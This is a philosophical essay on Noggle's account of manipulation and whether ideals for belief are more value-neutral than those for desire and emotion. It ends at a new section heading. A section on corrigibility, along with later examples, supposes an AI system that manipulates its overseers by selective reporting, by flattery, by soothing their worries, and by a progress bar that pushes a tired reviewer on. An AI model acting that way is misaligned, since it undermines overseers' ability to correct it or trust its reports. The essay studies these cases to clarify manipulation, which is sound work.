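# Are the ideals for belief more neutral than those for desire and emotion in judging manipulation?

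## What does it mean to judge manipulation by ideals for belief, desire and emotion?

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from two other forms of influence: rational persuasion, which offers a person good reasons, and coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. Guilt trips, flattery, nagging, misleading advertising and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgment so that she relies on yours) all lie between the two. Manipulation is an issue wherever consent matters. Many medical ethicists hold that a patient has not validly consented to treatment if a doctor manipulated her into agreeing, though they agree much less on which kinds of influence invalidate consent. Lawyers and regulators face the same difficulty with advertising and websites, and people who design AI systems have begun to face it too.

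Manipulation can't be defined simply as influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion, because plenty of innocent influence fits that description. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives little evidence of what he is like on other days, but hardly anyone would call him a manipulator. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle sorts more specific accounts into three rough families. On the first view, manipulation bypasses the target's deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. In a popular version by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, it works by staying hidden, though a teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing. On the second view, manipulation is trickery that gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief or a feeling of guilt that she has no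 cause for. On the third, manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion, though most writers in this family claim only that some manipulation works this way. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a physician who lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the physician. A few philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, deny that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will define the word.

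The trickery view is the one that needs ideals, because calling a belief or a feeling faulty means measuring it against a standard. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) set out separate standards for belief, desire and emotion. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls this the most influential account of manipulation, although he rejects it.

### Three levers

Noggle describes a manipulator as someone who operates another person's "psychological levers", which are belief, desire and emotion. Each has its ideals, meaning standards that a belief, desire or emotion can meet or fall short of. In his account, manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting, or further away, since hardly anyone's levers start there. He tests the idea on eight cases, several of which involve no deception.

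One ideal for belief is truth. A swindler pretends to be a police officer on the trail of a dishonest bank teller, asks his victim to withdraw her life savings, and disappears with the money. Getting her to believe something false is enough to make this manipulation. The other ideal is that a person should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to her situation. Noggle needs this second ideal for cases in which nobody lies. A charity that keeps quiet about how much of each donation goes on salaries may say nothing false. Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, works largely by insinuation and by drawing Othello's attention to things like a misplaced handkerchief, which would otherwise have meant nothing to him. Iago is a manipulator even when he tells no lie, because he knows that the handkerchief is a red herring.

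The ideal for desire is that a person should want most to do what she believes there is most reason to do. The story goes that students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. If the conditioning worked that way, Skinner came to want to stand somewhere he saw no reason to stand. Noggle points out that the case would be different if Skinner had come to believe that his lectures were clearer from there. The same ideal applies to temptation. Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Both things are true within the story. Satan is at fault because he hopes Christ will want to eat more than he wants to go on fasting, while still judging that he should fast. This ideal doesn't specify what is worth wanting, so a person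 with dreadful projects meets it perfectly if she wants most what she judges best.

Finally, an emotion should suit its situation, both in kind and in the beliefs it rests on. Othello's jealousy falls short because Desdemona has been faithful. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic. Peter should feel some regret, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, works to make him angry instead. Emotions also direct attention, as fear does to an approaching tornado, and ideally they make a thing stand out as much as it matters (an idea Noggle takes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa). He uses this idea to explain sulking. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing the restaurant, and Hansel chose last time. Now Gretel wants Lebanese food, and Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese. She already knew what he wanted, so the sulk gives her no new belief, but it plays on her sympathy so that she will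 give his preference more weight than she should.

On this account, whether an act is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer means to push someone, not on the method alone. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, to get a listener to give their suffering its proper weight, does not manipulate him. A psychologist who conditions a patient to want what the patient already thinks best is doing therapy, though Skinner's students used the same technique. Judging the direction requires some idea of where the ideal lies, so any doubt about the ideals is also a doubt about which acts are manipulative.

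### Whose ideals?

Noggle had no objective list of ideals. He knew of no procedure for deciding what is relevant to a situation, and he noted that reasonable people disagree about whether an event calls for anger or mere annoyance, shame or mere regret. He saw three possible standards for judging manipulation: objective ideals, which we would have to hope somebody works out; the ideals the target accepts for herself; or what the influencer thinks is ideal for the target.

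Noggle chose the influencer's view for two reasons. First, it keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since a liar asserts what he believes is false, whether or not it is. Second, it guarantees that at least one person can always tell whether manipulation has taken place. An influencer may not know the target's ideals, or the correct ones, but he is well placed to know whether he is trying to lead her astray by his own standards. Noggle thinks a rule against manipulation would make little sense for people who could not tell when they were breaking it.

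It follows from this view that a sincere influencer with bad standards does not manipulate. A racist who stirs up racial fear while sincerely believing that the fear is warranted is not a manipulator, just as a sincere flat-earther is not a liar. A child who sulks because he really thinks his wishes matter more than other people's is not a manipulator either. Noggle accepts this result but doesn't excuse these people, since racism and selfishness are also vices. He allows that the sincere racist might do something worse than someone who merely manipulates by pretending to be racist.

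Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, tests this result on harder cases. In one, a racist school principal tries to frighten a student from an oppressed group and stop her thinking clearly, because he sincerely believes that she ought to be fearful and submissive. In another, a man named Egon believes that other people's minds are in ideal condition when they serve him. On this view, neither man manipulates anyone as long as he acts on his convictions. But if Egon has a weak moment and is honest with a woman against his own interest, he does count as manipulating her, because he believes he is moving her mind away from its ideal condition. Werner thinks cases like this last one are the most damaging, and it is hard to disagree, since we could perhaps accept that the sincere racist commits some wrong other than manipulation, but it is much harder to accept that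 Egon manipulates a woman by being honest with her.

Werner also finds that the view gives a well-meaning influencer incomplete guidance. The influencer must use her own ideals to judge what is ideal for her target, whose needs and commitments may differ from hers. If she asks only what would suit her in the target's place, she may learn little about the target. But if she adopts all of the target's values, she has tacitly replaced her own standard with the target's.

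According to Werner, Noggle's view had changed somewhat by 2018. In a paper that year, he still used the influencer's standard to judge whether someone is guilty of manipulating, but preferred objective standards for questions of policy, such as whether health-care workers should use nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything). Anne Barnhill, who accepts the core of the 1996 account, adds that the target must fall short of the ideals in a way that typically does not serve the target's self-interest.

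In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle restates his account, defining manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. The change helps him explain pressure, which the older account handled poorly. In an example of Klenk's, a husband tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats what he has cooked, and he need not be trying to give her any faulty belief, desire or emotion. Noggle's answer, which he summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this sort of pressure works when the target gives in against her own better judgment, and that a weak-willed choice is a mistake just as a false belief is. This may not fit the wife, who could soberly judge that eating the meal is better than letting her husband hurt himself. Noggle has also changed his explanation of why manipulation is wrong. In 1996 he held that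 it was an affront to the target as a rational and moral agent, whereas he now holds that it is bad because mistakes are bad. But a mistake has to be judged against a standard, just as a shortfall does, and Werner, discussing a 2020 version of the account, observes that talk of mistakes seems to leave open whose point of view determines what counts as one.

### Overseers and corrigibility

An overseer is a person with the authority to check, correct or shut down an AI system. A system is corrigible if it lets its overseers correct or stop it and does not manipulate them to prevent this. Developers want to be able to correct a system because they may have given it the wrong goals without noticing, and a system with the wrong goals will usually achieve more of them if nobody changes them. The condition about manipulation is essential because a system could leave the off switch alone but convince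 the person at the switch that there is nothing to correct, by reporting selectively or playing on her pride in the project. The switch would then protect no one, because she would see no reason to use it. If the system may still give her honest reasons against a correction, we need to say where giving honest reasons ends and manipulation begins.

The forum essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* looks for a definition of manipulation that would withstand both specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of an instruction but defeats its purpose, and changes in the concepts the system uses to describe the world. The writer also worries that motives based on human desires will not restrain an AI well enough, since those desires can themselves be manipulated.

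The influencer's standard suits this job badly. An AI that took its overseers to be in their ideal state when they trusted it would be in Egon's position, and nothing it did to win their trust would count as manipulation. Requiring an intention is also a problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out variations in content and notifications and keeps whichever most increase some behaviour. Without any intention to lead anyone astray, it could end up influencing people in ways that would be called manipulation if a human had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this manipulation, but the dispute doesn't matter much to an overseer, because her judgment suffers either way. She needs a standard from outside the system, which means either her own ideals or ideals that hold whatever anyone thinks. Noggle avoided both because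 they are hard to know.

### The asymmetry claim

Some of these ideals may be harder to know than others. Suppose an AI tells an overseer that its new version passed the safety tests. It seems we could find out whether this leads her astray by checking the test logs. Suppose instead that the AI soothes her worry about the new version. Whether that leads her astray depends on how worried she ought to be, which depends on how bad a failure would be, and for whom. Examples like this make the asymmetry claim appealing. This is the claim that epistemic ideals (ideals for belief, such as truth, fit with the evidence and attention to what is relevant) are less value-laden and less contested than conative ideals (ideals for desire) and emotional ideals, and that applying them takes less knowledge of a person's values. If it is true, an AI might avoid manipulating its overseers' beliefs while knowing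 little about what they care about.

A standard can be value-laden, contested, or dependent on a particular person's values, and each of these could be true without the others. A standard is value-laden if nobody can state or apply it without judging what matters. It is contested if informed, reasonable people disagree about it. It depends on a particular person's values if one must know those values to apply it.

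The tornado example shows that a standard can be value-laden and yet uncontested. Fear is appropriate when a tornado is bearing down on someone. Calling her fear appropriate involves judging that it would matter if she were hurt, but nobody disputes that judgment or needs to ask about her values before making it.

Disputes can also arise when no values are involved. Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence always determines one correct credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) or sometimes permits several. Two philosophers who share all their values could study the same weather data and still disagree about whether 0.6 and 0.7 are both permissible credences in rain.

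We may need to know a person's values to apply a standard that is neutral about them. For example, Noggle's ideal for desire is that we should want most what we judge best, which he takes to be fairly obvious. Setting bread in front of a man may be temptation if he is fasting and thinks he should be, but it is hospitality if he has only missed lunch. To tell which it is, we must know what he judges best, but we need not agree with him or hold any view about fasting.

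Werner distinguishes two ways an ideal can be contested. People can dispute the general ideal, for instance whether an emotion should really be judged by what it makes salient, or they can agree on the ideal and dispute what it requires in a particular case. He thinks Noggle was mainly concerned with the second kind of dispute. The distinction matters particularly for belief, because few people deny that beliefs ought to be true, but a country can be deeply split over what is true about a vaccine or an election.

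Noggle does not set the ideals for belief apart from those for desire and emotion. When he explains why manipulation is wrong, he ties the ideals for belief and desire to rational agency, because a rational agent as such tries to have true and relevant beliefs and to act on what her reasoning recommends. He ties emotions to moral agency, because they attach people to whom and what they care about. He doubts the objectivity of relevance, which is an ideal for belief, and of appropriateness, which is an ideal for emotion, but he raises no such doubt about truth or the rule that desire should follow judgment. Werner reads him as open to some of the standards being objective and others not, and notes that he does not discuss how an account could allow for this. Such an account might well group the rule about desire with truth, and count relevance among the doubtful cases.

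## What makes a belief ideal, and does the standard depend on what the believer wants?

Of the ideals on Noggle's list, truth seems to depend least on anyone's values. He calls a belief "successful" if it is true, and credits the idea to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Her discussion is a good place to start looking for a standard that doesn't depend on what the believer wants.

### Belief and the world

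Anscombe describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man comes home with margarine, the mistake is his, and it would be silly to correct it by changing the list. But if the detective wrote down "butter", the mistake is in his record. Philosophers now say that the list and the record have different directions of fit. A belief is like the record, because it is mistaken if it doesn't match the world. A desire is more like the list, because someone who wants a war to end hasn't made a mistake just because the war goes on.

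It has proved hard to turn this into a definition of belief and desire. Michael Smith tried to define them by their psychological tendencies. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to last and to dispose her to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001) reply with counterexamples in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan's desire that the 49ers win disappears once they start losing, even though it was a desire. Smith could avoid the driver case by requiring that she believe what she seems to see, but then he would be using belief to explain what belief is.

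Lloyd Humberstone, in "Direction of Fit" (1992), appealed to background intentions instead. On his view, a believer intends, roughly, not to believe p if p is false, while someone who desires that p intends that p come true, given that she desires it. Gregory, in *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012), raises a problem for this analysis like the standard objection to Smith's. He thinks we should understand direction of fit normatively, in terms of what ought to happen rather than what tends to happen.

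Sobel and Copp have doubts about normative definitions too. If we say that beliefs ought to be true whereas desires can only be satisfied, we have assumed that we can already tell truth from satisfaction, which is most of what we wanted explained. But they agree that epistemic norms apply to belief and norms of practical reason apply to desire. They object only to using those norms to say what beliefs and desires are, and we can judge manipulation without such a definition. We need only the point that a belief is at fault when it doesn't match the world, and none of these critics disputes that. (The world's failure to match a desire doesn't make the desire faulty, but something else might, such as a conflict with what the person judges best.)

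### The aim of belief

Truth is often said to matter because belief aims at it. Beliefs don't have aims in the way people do, so philosophers have interpreted the slogan in several ways. Bernard Williams, who made it famous in his essay "Deciding to Believe", pointed out that people can't believe things at will. If someone knew she had acquired a thought simply by choosing to, whether or not it was true, she could hardly go on regarding it as her belief about how things are. David Velleman asked how believing something differs from imagining or assuming it, since all three involve treating it as true in some way. He answered that a believer, or some part of her mind that works without her noticing, adjusts what she accepts to get the truth right.

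Nishi Shah observes that a person deliberating about whether to believe that it is raining ends up asking whether it is raining, and looks out of the window. Someone deciding whether to imagine rain doesn't need to find out whether it is raining. Shah explains the difference by arguing that anyone who has the concept of belief accepts that a belief is correct only if it is true. Ralph Wedgwood holds that the fundamental norm of belief is that a belief is correct if and only if the proposition believed is true, and that the other epistemic norms hold because of this one.

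David Owens objected that if truth were one of the believer's goals, she could weigh it against her others. People do this when they guess. A quiz contestant wants to guess correctly but may settle for a quick guess because it is getting late, whereas nobody can settle a belief that way. The objection looks strong against Velleman's version but has little force against Wedgwood's, because a belief can meet or fail a standard even if the believer isn't pursuing anything.

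We can compare our beliefs with the truth only through our evidence, so we also need a standard for responding to evidence. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's evidentialism is the best-known proposal. They hold that an attitude towards a proposition (belief, disbelief or suspended judgment) is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence she has at that time. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, reports Kate Nolfi's claim that almost all epistemologists accept something like this.

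A belief can fit the evidence without being true, and manipulators take advantage of this. If the fake police officer in Noggle's example is convincing enough, his victim may believe exactly what her evidence supports, so an account of manipulation based only on whether beliefs fit the evidence would miss her case.

Evidentialism implies that a bribe to believe something is never evidence for it. Suppose someone offers you a million dollars to believe that the number of stars is even. You now have an excellent reason to want the belief, and perhaps to take a pill that would give it to you, but you know no more about the stars than before. Thomas Kelly, in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, asks whether the expected consequences of holding a belief can affect whether it is rational to hold it, and argues that the answer has important implications for regret,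 desire and fear. Fear seems to pass the same test as belief, since a bribe to be afraid of a harmless spider doesn't make the spider dangerous. So the bribe argument can't show that belief is special. If epistemic ideals are more value-neutral than ideals for desire and emotion, it must be because we can say what they require without relying on values.

### The accuracy argument

We can state exactly part of what the ideals for belief require of credences. A credence can be closer to the truth or further from it, though it isn't itself true or false. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a credence of 0.9 was closer than one who gave it 0.6. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading forecasts, measures this distance. To calculate it, we count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, subtract the person's credence in it, square the difference,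 and add up the squares for all the propositions. A perfect score is 0, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.7 in P and 0.5 in not-P. Her credences add up to 1.2, which breaks the laws of probability. Her inaccuracy score is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if P is true and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if P is false. Ben has credences of 0.6 and 0.4, so his score is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 if P is true and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 if P is false. Ben is more accurate than Ann whether P is true or false, and we can work this out without knowing what P is about or what either of them wants.

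Geometry shows why this happens. If we plot credence in P on one axis and credence in not-P on the other, the two ways the world could be are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and credences that add up to 1 lie on the line between them. The Brier score is the squared distance from a person's point to the point for the actual world. Ann's point is off the line, and the nearest point on the line is Ben's. By Pythagoras's theorem, her squared distance to either end equals his squared distance plus the squared distance between the two of them, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Her score is worse than his by 0.02 whether P is true or false. In the same way, anyone whose credences in P and not-P don't add up to 1 could have had credences that score better in both cases. Ben couldn't, because any change that brought him closer to one end would take him further from the other.

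Bruno de Finetti proved a more general theorem of this kind, and in 1998 James Joyce used the idea to argue that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. An older argument for the same conclusion relied on betting. If Ann treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if P is true and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if P is false. She spends $1.20 and is certain to get back exactly a dollar. This counts against her credences only if she minds losing money. Joyce wanted an argument that didn't depend on such preferences.

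Suppose Ann cares more about being right about P than about not-P, so we count errors about P three times. Ben no longer does better in every case, since he scores 0.64 to Ann's 0.52 if P is true. But someone with credences of 0.65 and 0.35 still does better than Ann in both cases, scoring 0.49 to her 0.52 if P is true and 1.69 to her 1.72 if it is false. Ann's interests can affect which alternative credences beat hers, but some always will.

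The measure itself is more open to doubt. If we added the distances without squaring them, Ann and Ben would tie, with 0.8 each if P is true and 1.2 each if it is false. The usual reply is that plain distance rewards overconfidence. By Ben's own credences, his expected score on that measure is 0.96 if he keeps them, but only 0.8 if he becomes certain that P. With the Brier score he expects 0.48 if he keeps them and 0.8 if he becomes certain, so he has no such incentive. This seems a good reply, and it relies only on the thought that being 60% confident is no reason to become certain, which has nothing to do with what Ben wants. Other measures also avoid the problem but penalise large errors differently, so we must still choose how to balance seeking truth against avoiding error.

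The argument doesn't establish which coherent credences (those that obey the laws of probability) a person should have. A flat-earther with a credence of 0.99 that the earth is flat and 0.01 that it isn't is as coherent as an astronomer with the opposite credences. To say that the astronomer's credences are better, we need evidence, and perhaps also a view about which starting credences are reasonable.

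### Reasons and goals

Instrumentalists about epistemic reasons think we have reason to follow the evidence and believe what is true only because doing so serves our goals, just as we have reason to carry an umbrella in the rain only if we want to stay dry. If they are right, our reasons to meet the ideals for belief depend on what we want.

The standard objection, which Kelly gave in 2003, is that people seem to have reasons to believe things that are of no use to them. If someone who doesn't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed comes across strong evidence that he was, she has a strong reason to believe it. This seems to hold even when someone would prefer not to know. In a version of Kelly's case that Willoughby quotes from Charles Côté-Bouchard, Max has missed the finale of his favourite television series and is looking forward to the rerun. A colleague who thinks he has already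 watched it shouts to him that character X died. Max would much rather not believe this, but he surely has a reason to.

An instrumentalist could say that everyone has the goal of believing truths. But this gives odd results, because a false or unsupported belief can lead to true ones. In an example of Richard Fumerton's, an atheist scientist can get a grant from a religious organisation only if she comes to believe in God, and the grant would help her discover a great many truths. Believing in God would serve her goal very well, but she would have no more evidence of God's existence than before. In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Berker (2013) objects on similar grounds to any theory that bases what we ought to believe on the value of states such as having true beliefs. He says most contemporary epistemologists hold such a theory. Even the accuracy argument involves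 a small trade-off, since if P is true, Ben's credence in P is further from the truth than Ann's, and his credence in not-P makes up for it. That seems harmless, because P and not-P are two answers to the same question, whereas the scientist gives up the truth about God for truths about something else.

Most instrumentalists have answered Kelly by looking for a goal that is always present. Mark Schroeder points out that an accurate belief about any subject might matter later. You probably don't care what the state beverage of Delaware is, but it could come up on a quiz show, and believing the truth about it has almost no downside. Hilary Kornblith and Adam Leite argue that it is important to follow epistemic norms as a general rule, because a person who ignored them whenever nothing was at stake might be unable to follow them when something was. Côté-Bouchard thinks everyone necessarily has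 the goal of acting on genuine reasons. Michelle Dyke relies on our communities' goals, which we may not share as individuals.

Willoughby doubts that any single goal is universal and thinks instrumentalists don't need one. He compares following the evidence to being healthy. Some people value health for its own sake, but it is also useful for nearly everything else people want, so even people who never think about it have reasons to look after it. He calls this kind of goal embedded. Castling would help a child win his first game of chess, so it is an embedded goal for him although he has never heard of it. In the same way, following epistemic norms helps us find food, keep our colleagues' respect and carry out long-term plans. Max has plenty of reasons to believe his colleague, who would feel distrusted if he didn't.

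The difficult case is an idealised Max whose only goal is to believe that character X survived. Willoughby accepts that this Max has no epistemic reasons, and explains the intuition that he does have them as a rule of thumb that fails in this case. He argues that we get used to treating epistemic reasons as universal because they apply to nearly everyone nearly all the time, and that being wrong about this Max does no harm because such a creature has probably never existed. He also thinks his opponents must accept a suspicious coincidence, that people learned to value following the evidence because it is useful and it then turned out to be valuable for an unrelated reason too.

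The explanation is plausible, but it commits Willoughby to saying that idealised Max isn't epistemically irrational even if, just after his colleague has told him that character X died, he believes he has no evidence of the death. Many philosophers will find that harder to believe than the coincidence.

For judging manipulation, though, we may not need to settle this. Willoughby doesn't commit himself to any particular list of epistemic norms, and he agrees that idealised Max violates them, denying only that the violation matters in itself. On his instrumentalism, our reasons for meeting the standard depend on our goals, but the standard requires the same things of everyone. A pure pragmatist is a more serious opponent, because she thinks that all reasons for belief are of one kind, and so might count a bribe as a reason to believe in the same sense as evidence. To defend value-free ideals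 against her, we have to insist that wanting to have a belief is different from having grounds for it, and the million-dollar offer makes that distinction hard to give up.

### When a false belief harms

Even if the standard doesn't depend on what people want, the harm in falling short of it might. Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, assume that a person's welfare consists in the fulfilment of her final desires, whether or not she finds out about it. A false belief can cause harm, as when it sends someone out to shops that have already closed, but they argue that it is often also part of a harm. Most people, on most matters, have a final desire not to be wrong, even if they rarely think about it. If Mary has such a desire and believes something false, her desire is frustrated, and that is bad for her even if the belief has no other effects.

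They recognise that people might lack these desires, and accept that the harm of being wrong depends on having them. They think that respecting truth regardless of whether anyone wants it would be idolising it. They also sketch an argument that everyone who has a false belief must want not to have it, since believing something may involve a tendency to track whether it is true, and such a tendency may be a kind of desire. They don't defend this argument, and suspect that it fails somewhere.

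Fehige and Wessels discuss a real advertisement for the painkiller Anacin-3, which said that hospitals recommend its active ingredient more than any other pain reliever. Readers tended to conclude, wrongly, that hospitals preferred the brand. Fehige and Wessels then imagine readers who aren't curious about the matter and will never make a decision that depends on it, and an author who didn't mean to mislead anyone. They think this deception would be permissible. If they are right, we need to know something about what people want to say whether the false belief was bad for them, but we can show that it was false just by finding out which brand the hospitals used.

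This separation is less clear for beliefs about one's own desires. Fehige and Wessels point out that people can be wrong about what they want, and that large parts of the economy encourage such mistakes. The standard for someone's belief that she wants a bigger car is still truth, but whether the belief is true depends on what she wants.

In all these cases, someone has already formed a view on a particular question. We need a list of propositions before we can calculate a Brier score, and evidentialism applies to attitudes a person has or is considering. But a donor to the charity in Noggle's example may never have wondered how much of her money goes on salaries, even though her beliefs about the famine may all be true, well supported and coherent. Noggle's ideal of relevance covers her case, but to apply it we have to say which facts matter to her decision, and the standards of truth and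 evidence don't determine which ones do.

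## What makes a desire ideal?

We can't say which facts a donor should attend to without some idea of what matters to her decision. To judge desires, we need to know what matters almost from the start. How much we need to know depends on which ideal for desire we adopt, and philosophers have proposed several that give different verdicts on the same case.

Suppose an overseer is reviewing the safety tests of a new AI system. It is ten at night, she is tired, and the review isn't due for two days. She judges that she should stop and rest, but she also wants to finish tonight. The AI assistant in her reviewing software shows her a progress bar and congratulates her on every page she completes. She already knew how many pages were left, so she learns nothing from this. But her desire to finish grows stronger, and she keeps going. Has the assistant moved her desire away from its ideal?

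### Wanting what one judges best

It has by Noggle's ideal, which is that she should want most to do what she believes there is most reason to do. She believes that is to rest. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment weakness of will, or akrasia. Noggle uses the term "motivational akrasia" for the same trouble in a person's desires, and describes two forms. She may have no desire to do what she sees reason to do or, more commonly, she may want to do it but want to do something else more. He says his ideal roughly includes a claim from Donald Davidson's "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), that our strongest desire should be for what we have most reason to do on balance. The words "on balance" matter because a weak-willed person usually has some reason for what she does. The overseer has a reason to finish tonight, since her colleagues could then start earlier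 tomorrow, but she thinks her reasons for resting are better.

This ideal is about which desire is strongest, so it isn't obvious how it applies if she already wanted to finish more than she wanted to rest, since the progress bar then doesn't change the order of her desires. Noggle counts pushing someone further from an ideal as manipulation, so he needs some way to measure distance from it. A natural measure is how much stronger the wrong desire is than the right one, since a larger difference is harder to overcome.

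As with the fasting man and the bread, we have to know what she judges best but needn't agree with her. But her judgment may be hard to discover. People say "I should really go to bed" without having decided that they should, and she may change her mind between ten and eleven.

The ideal also sets no conditions on the judgment itself. If the assistant had got her to think that she ought to finish tonight, her strongest desire would match her judgment, and any fault would be in the judgment. The same would be true if she wanted to finish so much that she talked herself into thinking it best.

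### Hume on final desires

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), allowed only two ways in which a passion can be unreasonable. It may be founded on a false supposition, like hope for something that doesn't exist, or it may lead someone to choose means that won't achieve her end. Otherwise, he thought, reason can neither justify nor condemn it. In his best-known example, a man would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, and Hume said that even this preference doesn't conflict with reason. He said the same about preferring what one acknowledges to be one's lesser good, which is very close to what the overseer does.

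Whether Hume would find fault with her depends on why she wants to finish. She may want to only because she thinks the company will release the system in the morning. If no release is planned, her instrumental desire (a desire for something as a means) rests on a mistake. But if she has a final desire to finish, meaning she wants it for its own sake, he would find nothing to criticise. To apply Hume's view, we need to know which of her desires are final and which beliefs the others depend on. This requires knowing a lot about her mind, but it doesn't require any view about what is worth wanting.

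Hume adds that even when a passion rests on a false belief, the judgment is, strictly speaking, unreasonable, not the passion. If we take him at his word, there are no ideals for desire, only ideals for belief, and violating those sometimes affects what people want. Ideals for belief would then be less disputed than sound ideals for desire only because no sound ideals for desire exist.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit replied that this argument depends on too narrow a view of reasoning. Hume took reason to deal only with truth and falsity, and a desire can't be false. But people have reasons for acting as well as for believing, so we might criticise a desire because its object gives nobody any reason to pursue it. Parfit points out that someone's reason for reading a book is seldom that she wants to read it. Her reason is more likely to be that the book is witty or explains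 something.

### What she would want if she knew everything

Many philosophers who agree with Hume that reason can't supply our ends still think that our actual desires are a poor guide. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, though they are incompatible and the marriage would fail, and someone who has no desire to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. On full-information accounts, what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew what her options were really like. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) applies a similar test to desires directly, calling a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts it with the relevant facts. Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual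 Good* that such theories are attractive because they still make a person's good depend on her own motivations, so she is likely to care about it.

The simplest version fails in the overseer's case. If she knew everything, she would already know what is on the remaining pages and would have no interest in reading them, but that hardly shows that she shouldn't want to finish now. Peter Railton (1986) avoids this problem by asking what her informed self, thinking about her actual situation and reasoning without mistakes, would want her to want. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives a related account of reasons for action, based on what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational.

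On Railton's version, the verdict depends on facts that perhaps nobody in the story knows. The overseer may be so tired that she will overlook a serious failure on page 80. Or someone may have set up one of the tests wrongly, and there is just enough time to rerun it if she notices tonight. In the second case, the progress bar pushed her towards what her informed self would want for her, although she judged that she should rest and the assistant knew nothing about the faulty test.

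Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. In a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), Sobel says that the limitations we imagine away help shape our capacity to value things as we do. Knowing what a life is like may require living it. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the resulting problem. If an informed person lives one possible life after another, she brings to each one memories that nobody actually living that life would have. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts at different times may conflict, and we need another method to combine them. Gwern replies that these problems are fatal only if we demand a procedure that never errs. A reader of his post suggests that when a person's informed selves disagree about two lives, neither life has to be better.

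Rosati (1995) has two objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. Rosati first argues that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and people may not care what their informed selves want. Someone who bluntly tells her friends their faults can't fully understand how they feel without acquiring empathy, but while she lacks it, she may be unmoved by what an empathetic version of herself recommends. Rosati also questions whether such an adviser could exist. Anyone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity would have to change so much between them that she would have no settled character from which to choose. Norlin thinks this shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, and notes that neither objection applies to theories based on what a person would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing.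 Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the worry about the informed self's authority by counting a person's ideals about what kind of person to be among her motives.

The overseer's choice is much smaller. She can compare an evening's work with an evening's sleep without becoming someone else, so the doubts about living many lives have less force here (they would return if the question were whether to become a person who always works late). Ignorance is the bigger problem, because someone trying not to manipulate the overseer has to work out what her idealised self would want. Sobel mentions a common complaint that we could never know much about what a highly idealised person would want, though he uses it to defend these theories. Critics charge that their supporters chose the idealisation to get answers they already liked, and he replies that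 nobody with that aim would choose one whose answers are so hard to find out.

Sobel was responding to David Enoch, who asked in "Why Idealize?" (2005) what justifies moving from actual desires to informed ones. Putting fresh batteries in a watch makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Similarly, Enoch argued, improving a person's desires makes sense only if they are meant to track something that is worth wanting whether or not she wants it. Sobel compares informing desires to a careful ice-cream tasting. Tasters clean their palates between flavours so that they respond to the flavour and not to toothpaste, but each taster's liking still settles which flavour is her favourite. The comparison seems right for ice cream. If Enoch is right about other objects of desire, however, a full-information account is only an indirect way of applying a standard for what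 is worth wanting.

Using informed desires to judge influence raises another difficulty. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) argues that a person's informed self can't want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her, and must have in mind a rational way for her to acquire any desire it does want her to have. Its reasonable recommendations are therefore limited by what it could reliably convey to her. In our case, an informed adviser who could tell the overseer about the faulty test would give her a reason to finish, while one who could only show her a progress bar would give her the right desire for no reason she could recognise.

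### Desires about desires

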